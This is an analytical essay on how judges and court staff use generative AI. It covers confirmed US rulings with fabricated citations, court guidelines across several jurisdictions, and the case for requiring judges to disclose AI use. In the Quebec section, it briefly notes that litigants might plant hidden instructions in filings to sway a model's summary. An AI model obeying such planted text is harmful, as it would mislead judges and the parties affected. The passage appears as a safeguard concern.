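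The judges' accounts remain unverified. Neither letter included the prompts or the AI tool's output, so an outsider can't tell whether ChatGPT invented the CorMedix quotations or the intern garbled real ones, or how much of the Mississippi order came from Perplexity. Both judges attributed the AI use to a junior member of staff. That is believable, since the survey found more use by staff than by judges, but it would also limit each judge's fault to a lapse in supervision.

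Grassley thought judges had been treated more leniently than lawyers. His letter to Neals listed lawyers who had been punished for similar errors, including one fined $5,000 for citing eight nonexistent cases. He later complained that some judges seemed to think "accountability runs only one way", in remarks the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

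He has a point, but fining judges over bad rulings would weaken their independence. Wingate wasn't fined, but an appeals court took a prominent case away from him and called his handling of it "a botch job" in an opinion that every lawyer in the state can read. The stronger complaint is about candour, since courts often order lawyers who file fake citations to explain themselves promptly and in public, sometimes under oath. Judges could explain their own fake citations on the docket within a week or two without losing any independence.

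### Errors expose use

This evidence comes from an unusual sample, because both confirmed cases came to light through errors that the parties were bound to notice. CorMedix's lawyers knew what their clients had said, and Mississippi's lawyers knew whom the plaintiffs had sued. If the model had instead left out an inconvenient fact or suggested a conclusion that the judge then adopted, the ruling would have looked ordinary to the lawyers, and they would have had no reason to write a letter.

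In both cases, the losing side also had the means to check. CorMedix had a large law firm, Mississippi had its attorney general's office, and both had just lost an important ruling. A prisoner who represents himself is much less likely to look up every quotation, and the winning side might not look at all, since it has little to gain from finding a mistake. Both cases also took place in a court system that puts its rulings online, where reporters can read them. Where courts publish few decisions, the same errors could go unnoticed by anyone but the parties.

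The tools used in these cases are also unrepresentative. The intern and the clerk used ChatGPT and Perplexity, which are general-purpose products, whereas the judges in the survey most often used Westlaw's AI. Jaitley and colleagues observe that legal tools can reduce the risk of fake citations by drawing on databases of real cases, but that it is harder to stop them making other mistakes, such as misdescribing what a court decided. If courts move from chatbots to legal tools, they will probably make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones like these, which are harder to spot.

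The number of exposed cases is a poor measure of how common undisclosed AI use is. It is the product of the number of rulings that involve undisclosed AI, the share of those rulings that contain a visible error, and the share of those errors that someone reports. Suppose there are 1,000 such rulings in a year, 2% contain a visible error, and someone reports half of those, so the public hears about ten cases. The next year there are 4,000 such rulings, but the models have improved and only 0.4% contain a visible error. If someone still reports half, the public hears about eight. Newspapers could reasonably report that the problem was shrinking even though undisclosed use had quadrupled.

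If the survey's figure of 30% holds for all federal judges, more than 500 of them use AI for legal research, while the Senate inquiry concerned only two. Most of the 500 have probably done nothing they needed to disclose, especially if they read the cases the tool found. But some of them, or their clerks, will have put a model's description of a case into a ruling without checking it, and where the description was right, nobody had reason to ask whether AI was used.

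## What judges are told about disclosing AI use

Since July 2025, the official advice to US federal judges has been to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but they do not have to. Courts elsewhere have mostly left the choice to the judge too, though a few require a record of each use. Some of the same courts make lawyers declare AI use in their filings.

The rules differ in whether they bind anyone as well as in what they ask:

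| | US federal courts, 2025 | California, 2025 | England and Wales, 2025 | Quebec, 2026 | Kerala (India), 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Interim suggestions, unpublished | A binding rule for administrative work; a non-binding standard for judging | Guidance | Recommendations | Mandatory policy |
| Permitted tasks | Assistance, but not core judicial functions | Each court may allow or ban AI for administrative work | Use as a secondary tool | Language correction, chronologies, purely descriptive summaries | Approved tools only; never for findings or judgments |
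| Disclosure | Consider whether, and to whom | A label on public work made entirely by AI; largely the judge's choice when judging | No general duty | No duty | No duty to tell the parties |
| Log | None mentioned | None required | None required | Optional trace of the judge's own earlier work | Required for every use |
| Who checks | The user | The user, under the court's policy | The user | The judge | The user; errors go to the principal district court |
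| Breach | No penalty mentioned | No special penalty | No special penalty | No penalty mentioned | Possible disciplinary action |

### Federal guidance that the public cannot read

A task force of judges and court staff sent the US guidance to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025, nine days after lawyers complained about the faulty rulings in New Jersey and Mississippi. The judiciary did not publish it, so outsiders know its contents mainly from a letter that the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) sent to Senator Grassley along with the two judges' explanations.

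According to the letter, the task force cautioned judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and urged extreme caution in using it for novel legal questions. It also said users should independently verify everything a model produces. Users are accountable for work done with AI, and so is anyone who approved its use. That would include a judge who lets a clerk use a chatbot.

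Judges are told to consider whether to disclose AI use, to whom, and whether disclosure is consistent with local rules, confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary", among other things. This allows for a judge disclosing AI use to one audience and not another. But there is no default for a judge who is still unsure after considering all this, and protecting the judiciary's integrity could be a reason either to disclose or to keep quiet.

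In March 2026, committees of the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, were still discussing whether to switch on the generative AI features in the legal research products that the judiciary buys (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026). Many judges in the federal survey had already tried Westlaw's version, so use seems to have begun before the policy was settled.

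A judge who is unsure about disclosure can also ask the Conference's ethics committee in confidence. In the six months before the March meeting, the committee issued 23 formal opinions, and its members and staff answered 783 informal requests. The report does not give their subjects. A judge who got advice this way could act on it without the parties knowing that the question had come up.

In September 2026, after another meeting of the Conference, Judge Sidney Thomas described the progress of the task force he leads. Its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, which would then go on the Conference's agenda. A binding national rule on disclosure therefore looks unlikely before 2027.

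Thomas was open about how courts use AI. His court, the Ninth Circuit, uses it to convert handwritten filings into readable text, which is useful because people without lawyers brought 49% of its appeals the previous year. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check whether filings meet their formatting and procedural rules. A Sixth Circuit judge explained that the software lets the clerk's office ask for a corrected document and does not reject the appeal. Courts find it easy to announce uses like these because few people would think worse of a judge for reading a typed version of a handwritten filing.

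Individual judges have written advice for their colleagues. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) describes one guide, published in August 2026 and based on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct. One of the guide's five authors is Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge whom an appeals judge had suspected, apparently wrongly, of using AI to reach a decision.

An earlier set of guidelines, quoted in EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, reminds judges that local rules may require them to disclose AI use. The guidelines link disclosure to the ban on ex parte communication, which is private contact about a case that excludes one or more parties. The comparison works fairly well if a chatbot gives the judge an argument that neither side has made, because the parties cannot answer it, but less well if the chatbot only corrects the judge's grammar.

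### California, New York and Pennsylvania

In California, rule 10.430 covers the use of generative AI by court staff, and by judges when they are doing something other than judging. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025) gave courts until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on generative AI unless they banned it. Standard 10.80 covers judges' work on cases.

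The Judicial Council of California (2025) requires a label on a work given to the public if the final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The label must name the system and describe how the court used it. The word "entirely" makes this duty easy to avoid, even by accident. For example, a leaflet on jury service written wholly by a model no longer needs a label if an employee rewrites one paragraph.

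California judges have discretion in many cases over whether to disclose AI use, according to Legaltech News' *California Judicial Council Adopts AI Rules for Judges, Court Employees* (2025). The duty to disclose is therefore firmest for things like leaflets and looser for a judge's reasons, which can lead to someone losing their home or their children. The council may have been reluctant to tell judges how to decide cases. The Missoula Current reported that Justice Brad Hill, who chaired the council's AI task force, said the task force had decided against recommending a ban because the technology changes so quickly, and wanted to make its use safe and transparent.

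Both provisions prohibit entering personal information, such as driver's licence numbers, into a model, and require users to review the output and correct its errors.

An interim policy covering both judges and staff in New York's state courts took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025). The policy allows them to use only AI tools that the court system has approved. PYMNTS noted that the courts did not immediately answer when Reuters asked how they would monitor compliance. Monitoring is hard because a clerk can avoid the controls on court computers by using a phone, which the court cannot see.

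Pennsylvania gives judges a reason to ask for advice before they use AI. Its supreme court ordered an interim AI policy in September 2025, effective that December. The Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *General Ethics Guidance No. 2-2025* (2025) explains how the policy fits with judges' ethical duties and notes that judges can also request an advisory opinion on their own situation. Following such an opinion carries "substantial weight" in any later decision about discipline. A judge who only reads the general guidance gets less protection. Even when a judge tells the board about a doubtful use, the parties may not find out.

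### England and Wales

The AI guidance for judges in England and Wales has gone through several versions. The latest, announced in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), replaced one that was six months old. It expands the warnings about bias and hallucinations, includes a reminder not to enter private information into public AI tools, and gives details of where to report accidental entries as data incidents.

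The guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A judge who has a chatbot condense a witness's evidence therefore need not tell the parties, because English courts have long treated such work as part of a judge's private preparation. But a judge who pastes the witness's address into a chatbot by mistake should report it, because that is a possible breach of privacy.

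In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promising a "cautious but positive" approach. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who choose, test and oversee AI tools. It complements the 2025 guidance, which individual judges still work from.

### Quebec's strict limits

Quebec's courts limited judges' use of AI more than most courts have, but went no further than most in requiring judges to disclose it. On 31 August 2026, the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts adopted joint guidelines, available as Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. A decision that cited nonexistent cases had made the guidelines more urgent, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts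 say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of their reasons. They also should not use it to find outside information that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information. This last limit addresses the complaint in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, where stray facts appeared in an arbitrator's award.

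The courts write that AI "must not be used" where it would shape the outcome or the reasons, but they present the whole document as recommendations, both in the text and in the press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). In the press release, the four chief justices declared that generative AI could not do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). They did not name anyone who would check compliance, or a penalty for a judge who ignored them.

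Judges may still use AI for some supporting tasks. They may use it to correct or translate text they have already written, put already identified facts in chronological order, look something up in a particular document, or produce a strictly descriptive summary. The courts distinguish "descriptive selection", which reproduces what someone said or wrote, from "normative selection", which involves deciding what is relevant or credible. A model may help only with descriptive selection.

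That distinction is attractive but hard to apply to a summary. Reducing 600 pages to four means leaving out almost everything, which requires judging what matters. The model that summarised the nurse's file in effect treated her colleague's remark as irrelevant. A chronology is safer when it is based on facts the judge has already selected.

The confidentiality rules narrow the permitted uses much further. Judges should not give a model draft judgments, notes on a pending case, legally protected information or any identifiable data. They should not submit recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. According to the guidelines' annex, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. A judge could perhaps submit a party's written argument after removing the names, but would first have to check it for hidden instructions that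 the party might have planted to influence the model's summary. The judge would then have to check the whole output against the original. The courts acknowledge that checking can cancel out the time saved, and it may often be quicker to read the argument instead.

The annex is a voluntary self-assessment in eight steps. In one step, judges check whether they formed a view before consulting the tool and kept a record of that earlier work, which is a sensible precaution against anchoring. In the final step, they consider whether the planned use would withstand an explanation to a colleague, an institutional review and a "hypothetical disclosure", but nothing requires them to tell anyone about it. The courts hope the guidelines will help the public understand what judges may use AI for, but litigants cannot learn from them what happened in their own cases.

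The guidelines may have restricted a practice that was already under way. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that by 2024 several judges were using AI tools on their own, "without institutional oversight", and that the court set up a supervised trial in response. Four months after it published the results, the courts still had no approved tool. Judges who had found AI useful now have strict advice against most uses and no official alternative. Research on shadow IT suggests that private use is likely to continue in this situation.

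The guidelines also address only judges, although in both confirmed US federal cases a junior member of staff used the AI tool. Leaving out staff is common in Canada. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed the country's courts, eleven said their judges' approach drew on the Canadian Judicial Council's (2024) guidelines, but only three had rules for law clerks. The Council's guidelines were meant to raise awareness of the risks, and they mention that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, which a disclosure rule can do little about.

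### Courts that require a record or disclosure

The High Court of Kerala, in southern India, has a stricter policy for judges in the state's lower courts. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out the policy's ten guidelines. Judges and their staff, including clerks and interns, must avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court or the Supreme Court has approved them. They may never use AI to reach a finding or a judgment. Courts must keep an audit of every use, recording the tool and how a human verified the output.

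*Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in District Judiciary*, an entry in a database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes, classifies the policy as mandatory and notes that a breach can lead to discipline. Such a rule is easier to impose on a lower court, which already answers to a higher one, than on the High Court's own judges, whom the policy does not cover.

In the Mississippi case, a record like Kerala's would have shown whether anyone checked the plaintiffs' names. But the record need not include the prompt or the model's output, and without them it can't show how much of an order the model wrote. It also relies on users to report their own AI use, and a clerk who breaks the ban on ChatGPT is unlikely to do so. No guideline gives the parties a right to see the record.

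Brazil's National Council of Justice was more permissive in Resolution 615 of March 2025. Judges may use generative AI to help draft a ruling and may choose whether to mention it there. If they use it, the court's internal system must log this automatically so that the court can compile statistics, monitor use and audit it if necessary. The log does not depend on a judge's candour, at least for tools connected to the court's system. A litigant may be no better informed than one in Quebec, but someone at the court can find out whether the judge used AI.

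In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that judges who use AI must be clear about the use, its extent and where the results appear in the case, so that the people involved can understand and contest them. The case concerned a judge in Cartagena who had openly quoted ChatGPT's answers in his judgment on a claim about an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which followed in December 2024. Of all these systems, Colombia's comes closest to protecting the right to object that the nurse lacked.

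### European and international rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools more than the judges who use them. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, and people must be told when one helps make a decision about them. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments before publication, are not classed as high-risk.

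A system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. A supplier might describe a tool that summarises case files as preparatory because the judge still makes the decision, but an omission from a summary can change the result. It is unclear how far the Act applies to a judge who uses a general-purpose chatbot, because the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The EU has postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

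European judges are also working on rules. The CJEU (2026), the EU's highest court, adopted an AI charter in January that refers to the Act. CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026) contains answers from national judiciaries, which an advisory body of European judges collected for an opinion on AI in judicial decisions. Council of Europe guidelines are more direct, and include the principle that the use of generative AI in judicial work and in drafting decisions must be transparent, and a guarantee of access to a human judge.

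UNESCO has written guidelines on AI for courts worldwide. It surveyed judges, prosecutors and other court workers, then invited comments on a draft (UNESCO, 2024). The final version covers transparency, auditability and the allocation of responsibility, and advises both judges and the organisations that buy AI systems, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. The Philippine Supreme Court built its framework on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC adopts framework on AI use in judiciary* (2026).

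A general principle of transparency is easier to agree on than a duty to disclose. The principle could mean publishing a list of a court's AI tools, putting a notice on its website or telling the litigants in a case that a model summarised their evidence, but only the last of these would help those litigants to object.

### What lawyers have to declare

Courts have been much readier to require disclosure from lawyers than from judges. Canada's Federal Court announced its policies for both parties and judges in the same month. It ordered parties to disclose their AI use, according to Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure, won’t use automated decision-making tools*. For its own judges and law clerks, it adopted seven principles, including accountability, and planned a trial of AI translation supervised by language specialists. It also promised not to use automated decision-making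 tools for the time being. That is a stronger assurance than most courts have given, but it does not create a duty to disclose each use of AI.

In the United States, disclosure duties vary from judge to judge. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes orders that require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some that also ask which tool they used and how its results got into the filing. The broadest orders cover any "use of AI". Lawyers can fall under these without realizing it, because legal databases have long used AI to rank search results. The contradictory answers in the federal survey suggest that judges, too, don't always recognize when they are using AI.

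Florida has both kinds of duty. Miami-Dade's courts have required disclosure of generative AI in filings since January 2026, according to *AI Disclosures in Court Filings* by Benjamin, a judge there. He stresses that the courts are not prohibiting AI. The state's supreme court then required lawyers to certify, from 15 June, that the rulings they cite exist and are accurately described, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026). Lower courts can punish lawyers, and people representing themselves, who cite fake cases. Citing a fake case breaches the statewide duty whether a person or an AI invented it, so the duty does not depend on anyone admitting to AI use.

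The Santa Clara County Superior Court in California requires disclosure of AI-produced material in ex parte filings, in which one side asks for an order without the usual notice to the other. The extra caution makes sense because there may be no opponent to catch a mistake. The same reasoning could apply to a judge's private use of a model, which neither side can check.

The Illinois Supreme Court's policy comes closer to treating everyone alike, since all users must understand an AI tool before using it and thoroughly review AI-generated content before submitting it in a court proceeding. Other courts address judges separately from people who prepare court papers. New York's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) attached separate documents to its annual report, including a nationwide study of rules on using AI to prepare court papers and a document giving ethical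 advice to judges and their staff. *Rhode Island Supreme Court Lays Out GenAI Guidelines* (Perez, 2026) reports that the state's supreme court changed its rules for both groups in June 2026 and added interim guidelines.

Courts seldom argue at length for treating judges differently from lawyers, but their guidance contains several reasons. The Quebec courts rely on judicial independence and the secrecy of deliberations. The US letter to Grassley adds confidentiality and judges' other professional obligations. Judges in England have never had to describe their preparatory work, so a duty to disclose AI use would be an exception. The roles also differ, since a lawyer who signs a filing asks the court to rely on it and vouches for its contents under existing procedural rules, while a judge gives reasons in public that an appeal court can correct.

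These are good reasons to protect a judge's prompts and private thoughts, but weaker reasons to hold judges to a lower standard of accuracy. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge who helped write two sets of AI guidelines for judges, points out in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that when lawyers make mistakes, courts punish them or dismiss the filing. "When judges do it," he says, "it becomes the law." An appeal can correct the mistake, but only if the losing side notices it and can afford to appeal.

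Judges could certify that someone has read every case they cite, as Florida's lawyers now effectively have to, without revealing anything about their deliberations. The closest equivalent in the rules for judges is Kerala's record of human checking, which stays inside the court.

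## Should a decision-maker have to say that AI was used?

The argument for a duty to disclose AI use starts from the right of people affected by a decision to challenge it:

1. People affected by a decision may contest its basis.
2. Material AI use, meaning use that could have affected the outcome or the stated reasons, is part of that basis.
3. People cannot contest what they do not know about.
4. Decision-makers must therefore disclose material AI use.

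The conclusion follows only if a right to contest a decision includes a right to the information needed to do so. It doesn't always. The nurse, for example, can challenge her suspension but can't read the notes her panel made in private. Several objections to disclosure are arguments for keeping AI use private in the same way.

### Who can contest what

A tenant facing eviction can answer the landlord's evidence and appeal. Shareholders normally have no right to argue with a board before it decides, and an interest rate decision has no parties. The argument therefore supports a duty to tell the parties in a court or licensing case that AI was used. For a board or a rate-setting committee, it mostly supports telling colleagues, who can challenge each other's views before the vote.

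It is harder to say whether a model's output is part of the basis of a decision. Suppose two judges decide identical disputes over a tenant's deposit. Both correctly rule for the tenant, in identical words. One judge spent two days working out the ruling, and the other asked a model for a ruling and signed it. Each losing landlord has the same text to attack on appeal. Volokh (2019), writing about AI judges before ChatGPT, proposed assessing an opinion by its quality and not by how it was produced. On that view, neither landlord needs to know how the judge reached the ruling.

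One reply is that good judging involves more than producing a good text. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Nathalie Smuha, who argues that we need an ideal of good judging before we can tell whether AI improves it. Her ideal draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes human virtues as well as legal knowledge. The second judge may not have exercised any of those virtues.

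A more practical reply is that the example assumes both rulings are correct. A landlord deciding whether to appeal doesn't know that, and courts have to write a disclosure rule before anyone knows which rulings are right. If he learned that a model had written the reasons, he would at least know to check whether the cited cases support them.

Suppose a member of the nurse's panel is unsure whether the wrong times in the patient records might have an innocent explanation. The night before the vote, she asks a chatbot and is told that hospital systems hardly ever log wrong times. She votes for suspension, and the panel writes its own reasons without mentioning the chatbot. The chatbot's answer is clearly part of the basis of the decision, and the nurse could have called the ward's IT manager as a witness to rebut it. The nurse would have the same complaint if the member had phoned a brother-in-law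 who works in hospital IT. Most panel members would recognise that phone call as improper, but they may not see asking a chatbot the same way because it can feel like looking up a word.

If the chatbot had instead pointed the member to page 212 of the file, where a witness had answered her question, it might still have changed her vote. But the nurse had already had her chance to argue about page 212. So the right to contest a decision justifies disclosing output that the affected person has had no chance to answer, including a summary that left out something in her favour, but not everything that could have affected the outcome.

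People can sometimes contest a model's mistakes without knowing that one was used. The lawyers in New Jersey and Mississippi found the fabrications just by reading the rulings. They would have had much more trouble spotting an argument that a summary had left out.

In March 2026, the Los Angeles Superior Court began testing software that processes the filings in civil cases and drafts tentative rulings, according to Kolmogorov Law's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI* (2026). California courts post such rulings the day before a hearing, and the judge adopts them unless a party asks to argue. A lawyer who knew that software had processed her brief could check whether the tentative ruling had missed one of her arguments, and ask to argue if it had. If she found out a month later, she would probably have to appeal.

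### Judges who have used AI openly

A few judges have published their questions to chatbots. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. He disclosed this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. In the opinion, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that "it no longer strikes me as ridiculous" to think a model might be useful for understanding everyday meaning.

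Because Newsom disclosed his method, other people could criticise it. Daniel Ho of Stanford said in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* that the method mistakes a chatbot for "a lookup engine for American English" and ignores how companies train and tune their models. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) goes further, arguing that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

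In *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, the judges disagreed about whether the danger was common knowledge. The majority and the dissent each cited ChatGPT queries, and a third opinion weighed the risks of judges using AI (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026, *Generative Gap Filling*). The judges could see and answer each other's queries before the court ruled, but a party who first reads a query in the published opinion can only challenge it after the ruling.

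Arbel and Hoffman think judges should sometimes tell the parties before using AI. In their experiments, they removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked people and models to predict what was missing. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88% of the time. But they compare a judge who privately runs a contract through a model to one who orders an expert report without letting either side question the expert. They think the judge should tell the parties in advance which model, version, prompt and settings she plans to use, or give the task to a neutral expert. For a general question about what a word means, they ask only that the judge disclose the tool, the query and how much weight she gave the result, so that someone can contest the method on appeal. They don't recommend using models to draft decisions, and say their experiments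 don't support it.

A good reason to disclose the prompt is that its wording can change the answer. Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed figures from Jonathan Choi, who had put five contested legal questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 2,000 different wordings each. On two questions, the model's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings. On two others, it changed in 28% to 52% of them, so a judge could have got either answer depending on how she phrased the question. If the parties have the prompt, they can try other wordings themselves, which they could not do if told only that the judge consulted ChatGPT.

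Other judges are open about their general practice. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for tasks including first drafts of orders, and trains other judges to use it. People with a case before her can find out that she might use AI, but they can't tell from this alone whether a particular order began as an AI draft.

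### The comparison with law clerks

Judges rarely say which paragraphs a clerk wrote, so it can seem inconsistent to make them disclose a model's drafting. The law professor Lawrence Lessig makes a general version of this point in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*. Lessig says that important people "constantly use others to do their writing" and that everyone has adapted by ignoring it. He argues that people who shame the relatively powerless for using AI should also "shame the relatively powerful for using staff". His follow-up essay, *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026), discusses judges and the rise of AI-written opinions. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, uses "AI shaming" to mean negative judgements associated with using AI, and calls the phrase in his title a classist slur.

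Lessig's point about fairness applies better to a litigant who can't afford a lawyer than to a judge, who already has staff. A duty to disclose also needn't shame anyone, particularly if it applies to every judge. But whether it is consistent to make judges disclose help from a model and not from a clerk depends on how the two differ.

A judge can learn why a clerk left a witness out of a summary by asking her, but a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the summary. A clerk must also keep cases confidential and stay out of those in which she has a personal interest, and she can lose her job or her career if she doesn't. The company that runs the model has whatever duties its contract and the general law impose. It can also change the model between the hearing and the ruling, perhaps without the judge noticing. A flaw in a popular model could affect the cases of hundreds of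 judges, rather than just the one a clerk works for.

A clerk may also notice that the judge has asked the wrong question. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel compares his clerk with an AI tool and writes that the clerk "understood the assignment".

Courts could narrow some of these gaps by running the models themselves. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) argues for a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which judges could test the most advanced models. In one respect, models are already easier to examine than judges and clerks, because a court can store the exact prompt and output, while nobody transcribes a judge's informal conversations with a clerk.

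The parties can't question a clerk either, so these differences affect them indirectly. They rely on the judge to supervise how material is prepared, which is harder when the judge can't question the source or be sure that it works the same way from month to month. This is a fairly good reason to treat undisclosed AI help differently from undisclosed human help, but a weak one if the model only shortened a paragraph the judge wrote.

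The public seems to see a large difference between human clerks and AI. In Kolmogorov Law's online survey of 400 Californians, 59% would trust a human clerk but not AI to summarise a business dispute accurately, 11% would trust only AI software designed for the job, and 19.5% would trust both equally. 91% thought courts should have to tell the parties when they used AI to prepare a ruling. The firm litigates in California and published these results as a press release. The result for clerks is more informative than the one for disclosure, because respondents had to choose, while a question about whether people should be told something nearly always gets a yes.

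### Responsibility and independence

Another objection is that disclosure adds nothing because judges are already fully responsible for what they sign. The US federal guidance also places that responsibility on judges.

But a signature only shows whom to blame for a mistake, and someone still has to find the mistake. Judge Neals was fully responsible for the CorMedix opinion from the day he issued it, but his responsibility did not help the defendants until their lawyers had checked the quotations. A professional who faces a heavy penalty for a hidden error has a strong reason to check the work, which makes disclosure less necessary. Judges seldom face such a penalty, so the objection is weaker for them than for, say, a surgeon.

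Judges also object that questions about how they drafted a ruling would threaten their independence. This objection is strongest when the questions come after the ruling, because a losing party could demand every prompt in the hope of finding an embarrassing one. A prompt such as "explain why the tenant's evidence is not credible" would also reveal which side the judge was leaning toward.

Arbel and Hoffman's proposal avoids much of this problem because the judge discloses a planned query before running it. Telling the parties "I intend to ask this model what this clause means" reveals little about who is winning, and they can suggest a better question. Advance disclosure would work less well for a draft judgment, which contains the judge's provisional conclusions. A court could disclose that a model wrote the first draft but not release the draft itself, or it could keep a confidential log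 for an inspector to check later.

A disclosure rule would also need to limit how the losing side can use the information. If disclosed AI use were in itself a ground of appeal, judges would have a strong reason not to mention it. Disclosure would be much less risky for them if the losing party still had to show that the model had introduced an error or an argument the party had no chance to answer.

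### Whether disclosure costs courts trust

The law professor Amy Cyphert told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* that AI could add great value in the federal courts but could also "undermine public confidence in the judiciary". Schlegel warns in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that courts will lose legitimacy if people believe that machines write their opinions. Employees who admit to using AI can lose their colleagues' trust, and judges who disclose it might lose the public's trust in the same way. If so, a duty to disclose could lead judges to hide their use of AI.

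Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, tested part of this question with 1,800 Americans. Each participant read about a judge who decided on bail or a sentence using expertise alone, expertise and an AI tool, or the tool alone. Participants then rated legitimacy and fairness on five-point scales and picked words to describe what they had read. The word score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones.

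| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy | Fairness of the process | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and AI | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI only | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

When the judge used AI alongside expertise, the legitimacy score fell by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small. But six of the seven questions behind that score were about judges in general, and one story about one judge is unlikely to change those answers much. The word score, which was about the story itself, fell about twice as far by the same measure, and far more when the judge relied on AI alone. Judges who disclose AI help should probably expect a modest loss of trust, or a large one if they left the decision to a model. That larger loss isn't a good argument against disclosure, because the public would have a real reason to trust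 those judges less.

Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may be more open to AI in courts. These participants rated judges' legitimacy higher overall, but the effect of AI use on their ratings did not differ significantly from its effect on other groups' ratings, so this result doesn't support the suggestion. A study by Kim and Peng, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), offers better support. It found that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI decisions more than the majority did.

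None of these participants had lost a case. They compared judges who used AI with judges who did not, and none of them learned that a judge had hidden AI use. Fine's experiment therefore measures how much disclosing AI use harms people's opinion of a judge, but not the harm from finding out that a judge had hidden it.

Decision-makers may also have more reason to disclose whether they used AI as the public becomes more suspicious. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that judges will use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy and that the public will become more cynical to avoid being fooled. If readers start to suspect every opinion, judges who write their own will also lose trust, and would benefit from a credible way to say that they wrote them.

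The worry that a duty to disclose would drive AI use underground is harder to answer. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge whom Judge Edith Jones seemed to suspect of using AI to reach a decision, had been trying to show colleagues how much time AI could save. The Bloomberg Government report, published before Jones's footnote, supports his defenders' account. It says he had AI draft findings only after releasing his own 130-page order, and that he thought the tools could have cut ten months' work to two. As JetStream points out, Jones herself wrote that "whether it was this case is uncertain". A duty to disclose won't reassure judges who have watched this happen unless courts also stop treating an admission as evidence of misconduct, and if nobody can enforce the duty, it would mostly burden honest judges.

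### Standard notices

If every decision carried the same sentence about AI, people would soon stop reading it. Such a sentence can also convey little, as it already does in some lawyers' filings. A federal court in northern Texas recently began to require lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI. Defence lawyers in a voter fraud case there stated that a tool had helped to prepare "portions of this brief", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), but they didn't specify in the notice which portions or what the tool did. Government lawyers ran defence filings through an AI-text detector and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT". One of the defence lawyers replied that they had turned to AI under time pressure after his colleague's medical emergency.

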